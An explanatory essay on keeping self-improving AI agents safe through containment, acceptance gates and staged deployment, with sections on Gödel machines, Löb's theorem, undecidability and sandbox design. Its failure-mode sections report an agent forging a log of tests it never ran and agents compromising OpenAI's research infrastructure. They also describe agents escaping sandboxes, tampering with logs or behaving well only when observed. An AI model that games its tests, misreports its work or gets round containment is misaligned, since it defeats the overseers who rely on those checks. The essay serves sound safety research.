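# Containment and staged deployment in place of safety proofs for self-improving AI agents

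## Self-improving agents and the ways they can go wrong

A self-improving agent is an AI system that proposes or makes changes to its own code, prompts, tools, weights or successor. Each such change, adopted or not, is called a self-modification. The strictest version of such an agent, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. No agent in use today comes with such a proof, so developers instead isolate the agent, restrict its access, test its changes, release new versions gradually and keep the old ones. How effective these measures are depends on what an agent can change about itself and how a change can go wrong.

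### What an agent can change

Most current agents consist of a language model and a program around it. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. The program gives the model instructions and tools, such as a file editor or a command line, and determines what happens to the model's output. An agent can rewrite this program without changing the model. Because the program is ordinary code, a reviewer can compare the old and new versions line by line and undo the change by restoring the old files.

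An agent might also change its own model's weights, by writing the script that trains the model further or by choosing the training data. People can read the script, but they cannot tell from it how the training will affect the model. Training shifts a vast number of weights slightly, and developers learn the effect mainly by testing the new model.

An agent might also design its successor, a new model with its own architecture, training data and training method. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the extreme case, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. What people learned by watching the old agent applies only partly to its successor.

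### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built an agent that rewrites the program around a fixed model. They dropped Schmidhuber's requirement of proof and put tests in its place. Their system begins with one simple coding agent, which has a command line and a file editor, and stores its working descendants in an archive. Each round has four steps:

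1. The system draws a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never drops to zero.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature, and writes that feature into its own code. The edited copy is the child.
3. The child attempts a set of programming tasks. In the runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, it gets ten tasks at first and 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising children go on to a total of 200.
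4. The child enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase. The system discards it otherwise.

The rule in the last step is an acceptance gate, which decides whether a self-modification is adopted. This gate is loose, since a child does not have to beat its parent. Zhang and colleagues chose a loose gate because a weak agent can have strong descendants. In the line that led to their best agent, a child scored lower than its parent twice, at rounds 4 and 56. The agent cannot change the gate. It can edit only its own Python code, and the code that maintains the archive and picks the parents is fixed.

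Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed frozen, so the whole gain came from changes to the program around it. Among other changes, the agent gave itself a finer-grained file editor and a routine that attempts a task several times and has a model choose the best attempt. The improvements also worked with a model not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

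The result was less clear on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of the larger gain probably came from luck or from overfitting to those 50 tasks. The improvement is still real, and the two comparison runs help explain it. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the edits, progress soon tapered off. When they dropped the archive and always built on the latest working version, one poor change made later improvements harder.

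These results are from 2025, and by mid-2026, according to Anthropic, newer models had saturated SWE-bench. The loop is still a useful example because Zhang and colleagues documented it and its safeguards so fully. They ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the code inside it can read, write or contact. They set a strict time limit for each run, limited network access and prevented the agents from modifying the host machine. They monitored scores and code changes, and the archive recorded the ancestry of every version so that they could trace a fault and return to an earlier agent. They did not deploy any of the agents in real software development. They report no harmful or malicious behaviour, but attribute the experiment's safety partly to the limited abilities of the models of the time.

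### How far automation has gone

By their own accounts, the large AI companies do not run a closed loop of this kind to produce their next models. Agents write code and run experiments, while staff choose the problems and decide what to do with the results. But the agents' share of the work has grown quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, as of mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same page reports that, in the preceding six months, people had still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

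As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In September the company added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, one of a set of measures that it intends to publish regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Huamani and Ortutay (2026) explain in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

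There is less outside evidence. The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that METR only tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Readers cannot check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

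Neither company has reached full autonomy. Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement in mid-2026 that "we are not there yet", and OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. In December, Anthropic's chief scientist wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that, given the uncertainties about alignment, developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. For now, people remain a large part of the acceptance gate, but Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge.

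### Four kinds of failure

A self-modification can break something. An agent that edits its own editing tool may ruin it and then be unable to repair the tool or anything else, so Zhang and colleagues built their gate around checking that the agent can still edit. Other accidental damage is harder to see. In one of their examples, a new testing tool that works well in one project may confuse the agent in another. Because nothing drives accidental damage towards the places where nobody looks, a test that exercises the damaged function has a fair chance of exposing it.

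Specification gaming means raising a score in a way that its designers did not intend. A loop that keeps whatever scores well will tend to keep these tricks along with real improvements. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which developed the system of that name with a university laboratory, describes an agent that forged a log of passing tests it had never run. Running the same test more often does not fix the problem, because the fault is in the test. Gaming does not require a hostile agent, since a search over many variants will find a weakness in the scoring code if that weakness is easier to reach than a real improvement.

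In slow drift, changes that each look acceptable add up to an unacceptable loss. Suppose that a test cannot detect a loss of less than 1% in some property, such as how reliably an agent refuses dangerous commands. If each of 80 successive changes reduces that property by 0.5%, every change passes the test, but the agent loses about a third of the property overall (0.995 to the power of 80 is roughly 0.67). This assumes that every change reduces the property, which may well happen if the property gets in the way of a higher score and the benchmark does not measure it. Zhang and colleagues warn that when a benchmark leaves out safety or robustness, the self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment over generations. They add that repeated self-modification may make the code too complex for people to follow. Anthropic similarly worries that today's rare instances of misalignment could compound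 from one model to its successors. Both warnings are forecasts. Zhang and colleagues did not observe such drift in their 80 rounds, though that is a short history for ruling it out.

The last failure is a capable agent that works against its limits. It might look for a way out of the sandbox, interfere with the logs, or behave well only while it is being tested. Unlike a broken tool or a lucky exploit, this agent can adapt to a new safeguard, so its good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence of how it will behave later. OpenAI has encountered at least part of this problem. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used to run training environments, then restored it under much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for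 successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

An incident like that shows that agents can cross a boundary, but not why they did. An agent may do so because it aims to escape oversight, or because crossing the boundary happens to be the quickest way to a high score, which is specification gaming with unusually serious consequences. Repairing the score may be enough to prevent specification gaming, but an agent that aims to escape would look for another way out.

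### Four engineering measures

The measures that developers use against these failures are older than AI, and an online shop uses all of them when it updates its payment software. Separation means keeping the agent apart from the systems that judge and control it, as when the shop's programmers cannot alter the tests that decide whether their update goes out. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, so a programmer fixing the checkout page gets no access to customers' card numbers. Together, these two measures make up containment, which limits an agent's effects on the world. Staged deployment means widening the use of a new version in steps, each conditional on the record of the last. The shop, for example, sends the update to 1% of its customers before the rest. Reversibility means that developers can restore an earlier version of the agent or of the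 data it changed, as the shop does by keeping last week's software ready to switch back on.

Zhang and colleagues used three of the four measures. They kept the selection code out of the agent's reach, restricted its access to the network and the host machine, and preserved old versions in the archive. They did not use staged deployment because they did not release the agents. A company that wants to use a self-improving agent has to deploy it, and the agent's mistakes will then affect real customers and data.

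## What a safety proof would guarantee and what stands in its way

A safety proof would rule out such mistakes before anyone deployed the agent. It shows mathematically, from stated assumptions, that a system never violates its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Unlike tests, which cover only the situations the testers tried, a proof covers every situation its assumptions allow. For a self-improving agent, the proof also has to cover versions of the agent that do not exist yet. A developer could try to prove in advance that all future versions will comply, or could require a new proof before each self-modification, as the Gödel machine does.

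### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer with a single lifetime that receives inputs, including rewards, from its environment and sends outputs back. Its starting software has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, interacts with the environment, while a proof searcher looks for worthwhile rewrites of the whole program, including the searcher itself. The machine's goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each state of the machine and its environment. In Schmidhuber's main example, this number is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

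The machine works as follows:

1. The programmer gives it axioms, statements that it may use without proof. They describe how the hardware changes from one time step to the next, what the memory contains at the start, which events bring rewards or costs, how the environment may react, and what the utility function is. The axioms also include the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. One example amounts to saying that a counter in the processor goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere.
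2. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives shorter programs more time. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so they cannot insert an invalid step.
3. Together with the proof, such a program writes a candidate rewrite, which may replace any part of the software.
4. The machine runs the candidate only if the proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. This theorem states that running the rewrite at a given time has higher utility than leaving the software as it is and continuing the search.

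The comparison in step 4 is the basis of Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem. If the axioms are consistent and the utility function can be written as a formula, the machine never performs a rewrite when it would have done better to wait for another one. If the machine does not rewrite itself now, it keeps searching, and the utility of searching already includes the benefit of any better rewrite it would find later. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not prove it. The same reasoning covers later changes, because a proof that a rewrite is useful must account for everything the rewritten machine will do, including its own further rewrites.

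"Global" here means the best among the rewrites that this searcher could find with these axioms. The machine does not make any improvement that it cannot prove, either at all or in the time it has. Proofs can also take very long to find. If the small programs are built from a set of ten instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10^20 of the search time, so finding its proof may take 10^20 times as long as running that program alone. AI systems have become much better at finding proofs since 2003, which shortens the search, but better search cannot correct a false axiom or a badly chosen utility function.

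### Usefulness and safety

The theorem concerns usefulness as measured by the agent's utility function, whether that function is harmful or harmless. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward for each parcel it moves, and its software slows it down near people. A rewrite that removes the slowdown would let it move more parcels. If the robot can prove this, it performs the rewrite, as the theorem guarantees.

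A penalty for injuries would help, but the robot would still accept some injuries if it could deliver enough extra parcels. Because the utility is an average over possible outcomes, a rewrite can pass even if it carries a small risk of disaster. If a rewrite gains 10 points for certain and has a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million points, its expected gain is 9 points, and the machine adopts it. Schmidhuber allows other utility functions, such as one based on the worst case. A designer could also set the utility to 1 if the machine obeys its specification for its whole life and to 0 otherwise. The expected utility would then be the probability of full compliance.

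Even this version only compares two options, so if the starting software has a 40% chance of breaking the specification, a rewrite with a 39% chance counts as an improvement. To turn the Gödel machine into a safety proof, a designer would have to prove that the starting software complies and require every rewrite to preserve compliance. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed rule, under which the machine accepts a rewrite that provably does not make things worse, which would suit a designer who cares mainly about preserving compliance.

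The machine can replace its utility function only if the new one is better according to the old one. This prevents a rewrite from swapping the goal for one that is easier to satisfy. It also preserves any mistake in the original goal, because a correction would have to score better under the mistaken goal.

### False or missing axioms

Even a well-chosen utility function gives no protection if the axioms are false. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms do not contradict each other, but axioms can meet that condition and still be wrong about the world. Any proof that relies on such axioms may be useless in practice, even if it is formally correct.

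Hardware is the easiest part to describe because engineers know how a processor is supposed to work. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware is prone to error and suggests axioms that give probabilities for what the hardware will do. The machine then proves only that something is true with some probability, which would still be a strong guarantee if the probabilities in the axioms were right.

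The environment is harder to specify. Schmidhuber's axioms describe a set of possible environments, and the designer chooses how large that set is. A very large set, such as every environment a computer could simulate, probably includes the real one, but few interesting statements hold for all its members. A smaller set makes proofs easier but is more likely to exclude the real environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) adds that a real agent is part of the environment it reasons about. Its model of the world has to fit inside that world, so the model has to leave things out, and the agent also has to reason about itself as part of the model.

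For an agent built around a language model, the axioms could describe the model itself exactly, since its output follows from its weights by arithmetic. The difficulty is in proving what effects that output will have. A proof that the agent never issues a certain command only has to cover the characters it outputs, but a proof that it never causes a customer to lose money would also need axioms about the bank, the customer and the other software involved.

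A safety proof also needs a formal definition of harm. A rule like "the agent never deletes files outside its working folder" is easy to write as a formula, but "the agent never deletes anything the user wanted to keep" is harder because it depends on the user's wishes, which aren't recorded in any file.

Errors in the axioms are especially dangerous in a system that searches for improvements. If the axioms wrongly imply that some action has no downside, a rewrite that relies on it may be easier to prove useful than a real improvement, and the system is likely to find that rewrite first. This is a form of specification gaming in which the system exploits a false axiom instead of a faulty test.

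### Löb's theorem and tiling agents

Even if all the axioms are true, an agent that insists on proof has a problem if its successor also reasons by proof. Let T be the theory they share, consisting of their axioms and rules of inference. The agent acts only when T proves that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check every action of the successor beforehand, because the successor will meet new situations and may think of actions that the agent would not. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore proposed what they call the Vingean principle. Under this principle, an agent must be able to trust a successor whose decisions it cannot predict, based on more general facts about that successor.

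The obvious general argument is that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe, and any action T proves safe is safe, so the successor will act safely.

To use this argument, the agent needs T to prove "if T proves P, then P", where P stands for "this action is safe". Löb's theorem (1955) rules this out in almost every useful case, because T proves "if T proves P, then P" only when T already proves P. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes the same limit. The agent could therefore approve only those actions of its successor that it could prove safe itself, which leaves little reason to build a successor.

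The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". The argument then has five steps:

1. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent, within T, to "if T proves S, then P". Gödel's methods make this possible in any theory that includes basic arithmetic.
2. Suppose that T proves S. Then T proves "if T proves S, then P". T can also verify that it has proved S, and by combining these two results it proves P. T is strong enough to carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
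3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". Together with step 2, this means that T proves "if T proves S, then P".
4. The sentence at the end of step 3 is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. T can verify the proof of S from step 4. With step 3, it follows that T proves P.

If P is a false statement such as "0 = 1", the theorem shows that a theory that could prove that everything it proves is true would also prove that 0 = 1. The problem also arises outside arithmetic. Researchers in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics of knowledge and belief to model agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of this kind become inconsistent for the same reason once agents can reason about their own reasoning, and it proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency. The obstacle remains for reasoners with limited time and memory,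 because a version of Löb's theorem holds for them too.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied Löb's theorem to self-modification and named the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory that the agent's own theory can prove reliable. But each successor must then use a weaker theory than the last, and if the first agent starts with a fixed number of levels of strength, its descendants eventually run out of them.

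Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that this decline is avoidable. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions of an endless series of agents in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and the agents' deductive power never falls below a level set at the start. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote that their methods only partly resolve the underlying puzzles. Weaver adds another solution, based on assertibility, a weaker notion than truth. He also makes the more practical suggestion of letting the second agent think but not act, which makes the problem much easier. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite.

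Later researchers have tried several other approaches. *Working through a small tiling result* studies a toy agent that accepts a piece of chocolate and approves only good successors, and shows that this agent does not tile. The paper attributes the failure to the need for a proof of limited length to show that future proofs of any length are reliable. It suggests having the agent prove a weaker claim about each new successor as it arises.

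Another route is to give up certainty. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents tile. Demski and colleagues supply tiling results for agents of this kind. Their agent chooses a policy, a table that assigns an action to every possible observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which set other entries in the table. Each policy that includes self-modifications has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without them. If the agent expects equal utility from policies with the same outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

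This result gives limited reassurance. An agent that does not prefer to modify itself may still be indifferent to doing so, and the property it preserves is the pursuit of its utility function, whatever that function is. Demski and colleagues are also dissatisfied with the result because their agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation and so never has to trust a later decision. They prove a similar result for an agent that chooses one action at a time, but only by assuming that its separate choices are well coordinated, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". They then replace this assumption with narrower ones, but according to *Tiling Without Omniscience*, the resulting theorem still requires the agent to know all the logical consequences of its beliefs. That work finds that an error in the agent's knowledge of its own future choice carries into the final result without growing,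 so the result holds approximately if the error is small. For full tiling, the error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learns.

Demski has since removed one of the 2025 paper's unrealistic assumptions, that self-modifications always work as intended. *Understanding Trust: Project Update* describes a follow-up in which any action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. The central question remains open. MATS's profile *Abram Demski* describes a research project that models human and AI progress as two idealised reasoners with limited computing power and aims to work out when one should trust the other. Demski and colleagues write that tiling theorems are still far from yielding significant practical advice.

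The Löbian obstacle is less of a barrier for today's agents than this history might suggest. It arises when an agent has to prove that its successor's reasoning is reliable. If people already trust the theory T, they can install a fixed proof checker outside the agent and require a proof for every risky action and every self-modification. The agent then never has to prove that T is reliable. However, it cannot replace the checker or adopt a stronger theory without human help, a restriction similar to the one imposed by the fixed selection code in Zhang and colleagues' system. Someone also still has to find all the proofs.

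### Undecidability

Even with a proof checker, a developer cannot build a program that correctly reports, for every proposed self-modification, whether it is safe. This limit stems from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program with a given input eventually stops. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers it correctly for every program and input.

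Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used the halting problem to show that harm is undecidable too. They assume that a program called Harm can tell, for every program and input, whether running it will harm people. From this assumption they derive a contradiction:

1. Take any program M and any input I. Running M on I does no harm by itself, because M is cut off from the outside world.
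2. Write a new program that first runs M on I and then, if M stops, carries out an action known to harm people.
3. The new program harms people if M stops on I, and does not harm them if M runs forever.
4. Apply Harm to the new program. Its answer also settles whether M stops on I.

Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that runs forever without doing anything lacks the property, and some program B has it. To test whether a program M halts on input I, we can write a new program that runs M on I and then behaves exactly like B. The new program has the property if M halts and lacks it otherwise, so a test for the property would solve the halting problem.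 If the program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude from their result that no procedure can contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They define containment as a control strategy that blocks a machine whenever it would do harm and lets it act at all other times. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input.

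The proof is correct, but it rules out less than the title suggests. It shows that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program, which leaves open whether any particular program can be proved safe. A program that prints one word and stops provably does not delete files, and engineers have machine-checked proofs of much more complicated software. A checker can also refuse any change that lacks a proof. It will then reject some safe changes, but if its axioms are true, it will never accept an unsafe one.

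The halting problem is undecidable because the programs in these theorems may use unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle one could follow it until it stopped or repeated a state. This would rarely help in practice, since a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states. Developers can more easily set a time limit and treat any program that exceeds it as a failure. Schmidhuber similarly argues that the infinite range of programs in Rice's theorem matters little to a machine that deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

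*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of argument to an acceptance gate. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts every real improvement. The paper shows that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both. Suppose that the current agent scores 0 on some task, and that a proposed new version contains a copy of the gate and runs it on itself. If the gate accepts the new version, that version scores 0, which is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects the new version, that version scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement and is not complete.

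Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result nearly restates Rice's theorem. They add a concrete example of a self-modification that defeats the gate by predicting its decision. They also show that an easier task, finding just one improvement among the agent's proposals whenever there is one, is impossible. Any search procedure will fail for some source of proposals, even if it can read the code that generates them. Randomizing the gate does not solve the problem, because no gate can keep its chance of error at or below one third for every proposal.

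A gate that accepts only self-modifications with a valid proof would reject the version in this example, missing an improvement but accepting nothing harmful. The Gödel machine likewise ignores improvements that it cannot prove. The practical question is how many useful changes such a gate would reject, which cannot be inferred from undecidability. If nearly all valuable changes to a language model lack proofs, a company that insists on proofs will make very little progress and face pressure to relax the rule.

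### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think proof could nevertheless become a practical basis for AI safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a programme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then certifies, in a form others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or a bound on the probability of a violation.

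This approach does not require people to understand or trust the AI. An untrusted system can search for a proof, and a short, simple program can check it, since checking a proof is far easier than finding one. As AI systems become better at mathematics, they should be able to supply proofs that people could not. People can also read the world model and the specification and debate them before anything goes wrong, which is much harder to do with a neural network's weights. The verifier needs to certify only the systems that people want to use and may reject the rest, so undecidability does not rule out this plan.

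Critics mostly accept the logic but doubt that anyone can supply the world model and the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of it, and that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model. Even with a good model, Dickson adds, the starting conditions would often be too hard to measure. Alfonseca and colleagues made a similar objection in 2016. They wrote that formal verification works for highly restricted programs and inputs, as in train scheduling, whereas people would want a superintelligence to work on problems such as epidemics and poverty, where the input is the state of the world. This objection is a practical judgement that their theorem does not establish.

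Supporters answer, in part, that a world model can allow for a range of outcomes instead of predicting exactly what will happen. If the specification holds for every outcome in the range, it also holds for the real one, provided that reality lies within the range. A model of a drone, for example, can allow for any wind up to a certain speed without forecasting the weather. Similarly, a specification can forbid the drone to leave a certain area without defining everything that people value. This works well for physical machines with narrow tasks. It works less well for an agent that writes software or gives advice, because its effects depend on what people do with its output, and a model that allows for every human reaction would allow for almost any result.

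Moser and colleagues show that a gate can recover its guarantees if it tests a limited number of proposals for a limited time and judges them only by their score in that period. A program can then run every proposal to the time limit and identify any real improvement in the limited score. This supports the view that sensible restrictions make guarantees possible. But Moser and colleagues also construct a series of self-modifications in which the limited score rises every time while the true score falls, so even a perfectly reliable gate would pass every one. For example, if each test of an agent lasts an hour, each new version might work a little faster during that hour by leaving behind temporary files that fill the disk after a week of use.

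A proof that an agent meets a specification does not prevent slow drift in whatever the specification leaves out. On present evidence, critics of safety proofs have the stronger case for agents that act in the open world, because nobody has written a specification of harm, or a world model, that would cover such an agent. Supporters have the stronger case when the specification is about the computer itself. An example is "No code that the agent writes can change the files of the evaluator", where the evaluator is the program that scores the agent. This specification concerns memory, permissions and hardware, so proving it does not require a theory of human welfare. The proof can remain valid however the agent rewrites itself, as long as the code that enforces the boundary stays fixed.

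## Separation between the agent, its evaluator and the world

A self-improving agent needs two boundaries, one around its evaluator and one between the agent and the outside world. People often call both "sandboxing", but they protect different things, and either can fail while the other holds.

The outer boundary is the sandbox around the agent's code. The inner boundary separates the modifiable part of the system, which is everything the agent may change about itself, from the protected part, which it cannot write to. The protected part contains the evaluator, the permissions, the logs and the acceptance gate. If a developer puts an agent on a computer with no network connection but leaves the test files in its working folder, the agent cannot harm anyone outside, but it can rewrite the tests, which makes its score meaningless. Moving the tests to another machine prevents the agent from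 altering them, but if the developer also gives it an open internet connection, it can do harm while working on the tests.

A ban on writing to the evaluator may still be too weak. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the process that improves the agent cannot read, train on or modify the evaluator. An agent that can read the tests can write code that works only for those tests, and a model trained on the answers can repeat them without learning the task.

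### The confinement problem

Research on the outer boundary began long before anyone built such agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to its owner. Denying the program access to other files does not settle this, because information can leave in three ways:

- Storage channels are places where the program can write something that another program later reads, such as a temporary file.
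- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. If the owner receives a bill for each use, the program can encode data in the amount.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information. The program can vary how heavily it loads the computer, for instance, and another program on the same machine can read the variations as a message.

Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson considered such total isolation impractical, since a program calls the operating system even to open a file. The alternative is to let it call only programs that are trusted or are themselves confined. The customer must also determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels, for example by calculating the bill from a published price list. The operating system then enforces these choices, if necessary by slowing the program down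 or adding meaningless disk activity. This can be inefficient, so Lampson suggested that some customers might accept a small leak and limit its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that closing the storage and legitimate channels adds little overhead, while closing the covert ones slows the system unreasonably.

Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so a designer cannot know that they have found them all. Confinement also does not ensure that a program performs as advertised. Lampson saw no general technical solution to that problem other than certifying the program, though a customer can at least notice wrong results.

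One of Lampson's assumptions is that a confined program is memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one run to the next. Self-improving agents do not satisfy this assumption. A developer can erase an agent's sandbox after every run, but any self-modification that the gate accepts carries over into the next sandbox. The agent's code is therefore a storage channel, and the developer cannot close it without ending the self-improvement.

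### Containers for testing AI

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) extended the question to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-level ability across most tasks. They wanted a container in which researchers could test such a system safely and trust the results. But the tests that would show whether a system is safe to test may themselves be unsafe.

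One example is an agent trained to get a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs in such games that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest number the game can store. An agent might find the same bugs. If the program around the game can store a larger number, the agent has a reason to break into that program too, and then into the server. This would breach the sandbox even though the agent was only trying to raise its score.

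Babcock and colleagues list six requirements for a container:

- It has no unintended inputs or outputs, including radio interference and deleted files left on a disk.
- The agent cannot falsify log files or debugging information.
- Reliable checks run alongside the agent and shut it down if something looks wrong. The agent can neither remove these "tripwires" nor study them in detail.
- Researchers can repeat a run exactly.
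- They can restore the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- Tests that share hardware cannot exchange information.

An air gap, the physical disconnection of a computer from all networks, is insufficient because much of this list concerns the integrity of the tests. It makes escape harder but leaves the test data, the monitoring and the hardware exposed to the agent.

Containment also has drawbacks, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) distinguishes three levels by how severe these are. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and virtual machines. Medium containment adds modest burdens, such as constant outside supervision or measures to stop the AI accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment severely limits the system's usefulness, for example by allowing it to answer only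 a few yes-or-no questions. Babcock and colleagues thought that light containment would probably not suffice for an AGI that had demonstrated self-improvement, and that a company using heavy containment would fall behind its competitors. The sandboxes around the Darwin Gödel Machine were light by this standard, although that system was far from the AGI they had in mind.

Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing and virtualization tool they examined had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. They therefore recommended using several dissimilar layers rather than relying on a single product, with alarms that alert the developers when an inner layer fails. OpenAI's July 2026 incident confirmed that agents can get past such boundaries in practice. Babcock and colleagues saw containment as a tool for developing AI systems that would be safe without it, not as a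 long-term solution.

### The Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a working system with both boundaries. Its research agent looks for solutions a program can check, such as smaller quantum circuits, and can propose changes to its own prompts and tools. In October 2026 Ganesan, an independent researcher, ran it on fourteen problems over six days and spent roughly $180 on the models. Four of its results in quantum information improved on the best published ones.

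Ganesan calls the protected part the kernel and the modifiable part the genome. The genome contains the prompts, tools, skills, a "playbook" of lessons from past runs, and the procedure for proposing changes. The kernel contains the scorers, the hidden tests, the archive of old versions, the spending limits and the gate. Anything the agent might have a legitimate reason to change belongs in the genome, and anything that would let it change its own grade belongs in the kernel.

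An attempt at a problem goes as follows:

1. The kernel starts a fresh sandbox, with the network off by default. The sandbox contains the genome, the problem and the public test material, but no kernel code, scorers, hidden tests or passwords.
2. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 works there for up to about an hour. It writes and runs its own search code and leaves a solution and a notebook.
3. The kernel scores the solution in a separate sandbox, on both the public and the hidden tests. Agents see only the public scores.
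4. The kernel keeps its own record of the tools the agent used and does not rely on the agent's account.

Changes to the genome must pass the gate. A second agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, studies the records of recent runs and proposes one edit, along with a prediction of what it will improve. The kernel rejects the edit at once if it touches more than 12 files or changes any byte of the kernel. Otherwise the kernel runs the old and new versions on five small programming tasks, scored from 0 to 1, and holds out two of the tasks as a separate check. The edit fails if the score on either set of tasks drops by more than 0.03, a margin that allows for noise, or if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much to run. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for human review, because a jump that large may well come from a fault in the test.

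The gate has evaluated only one change that the system wrote for itself. After 16 runs, the system derived four lessons for its playbook, such as not repeating searches already recorded in earlier notes. With these lessons, the score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on the first set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the held-out set. The gate rejected the change because the cost rose from $2.72 to $5.50, or 2.02 times the original.

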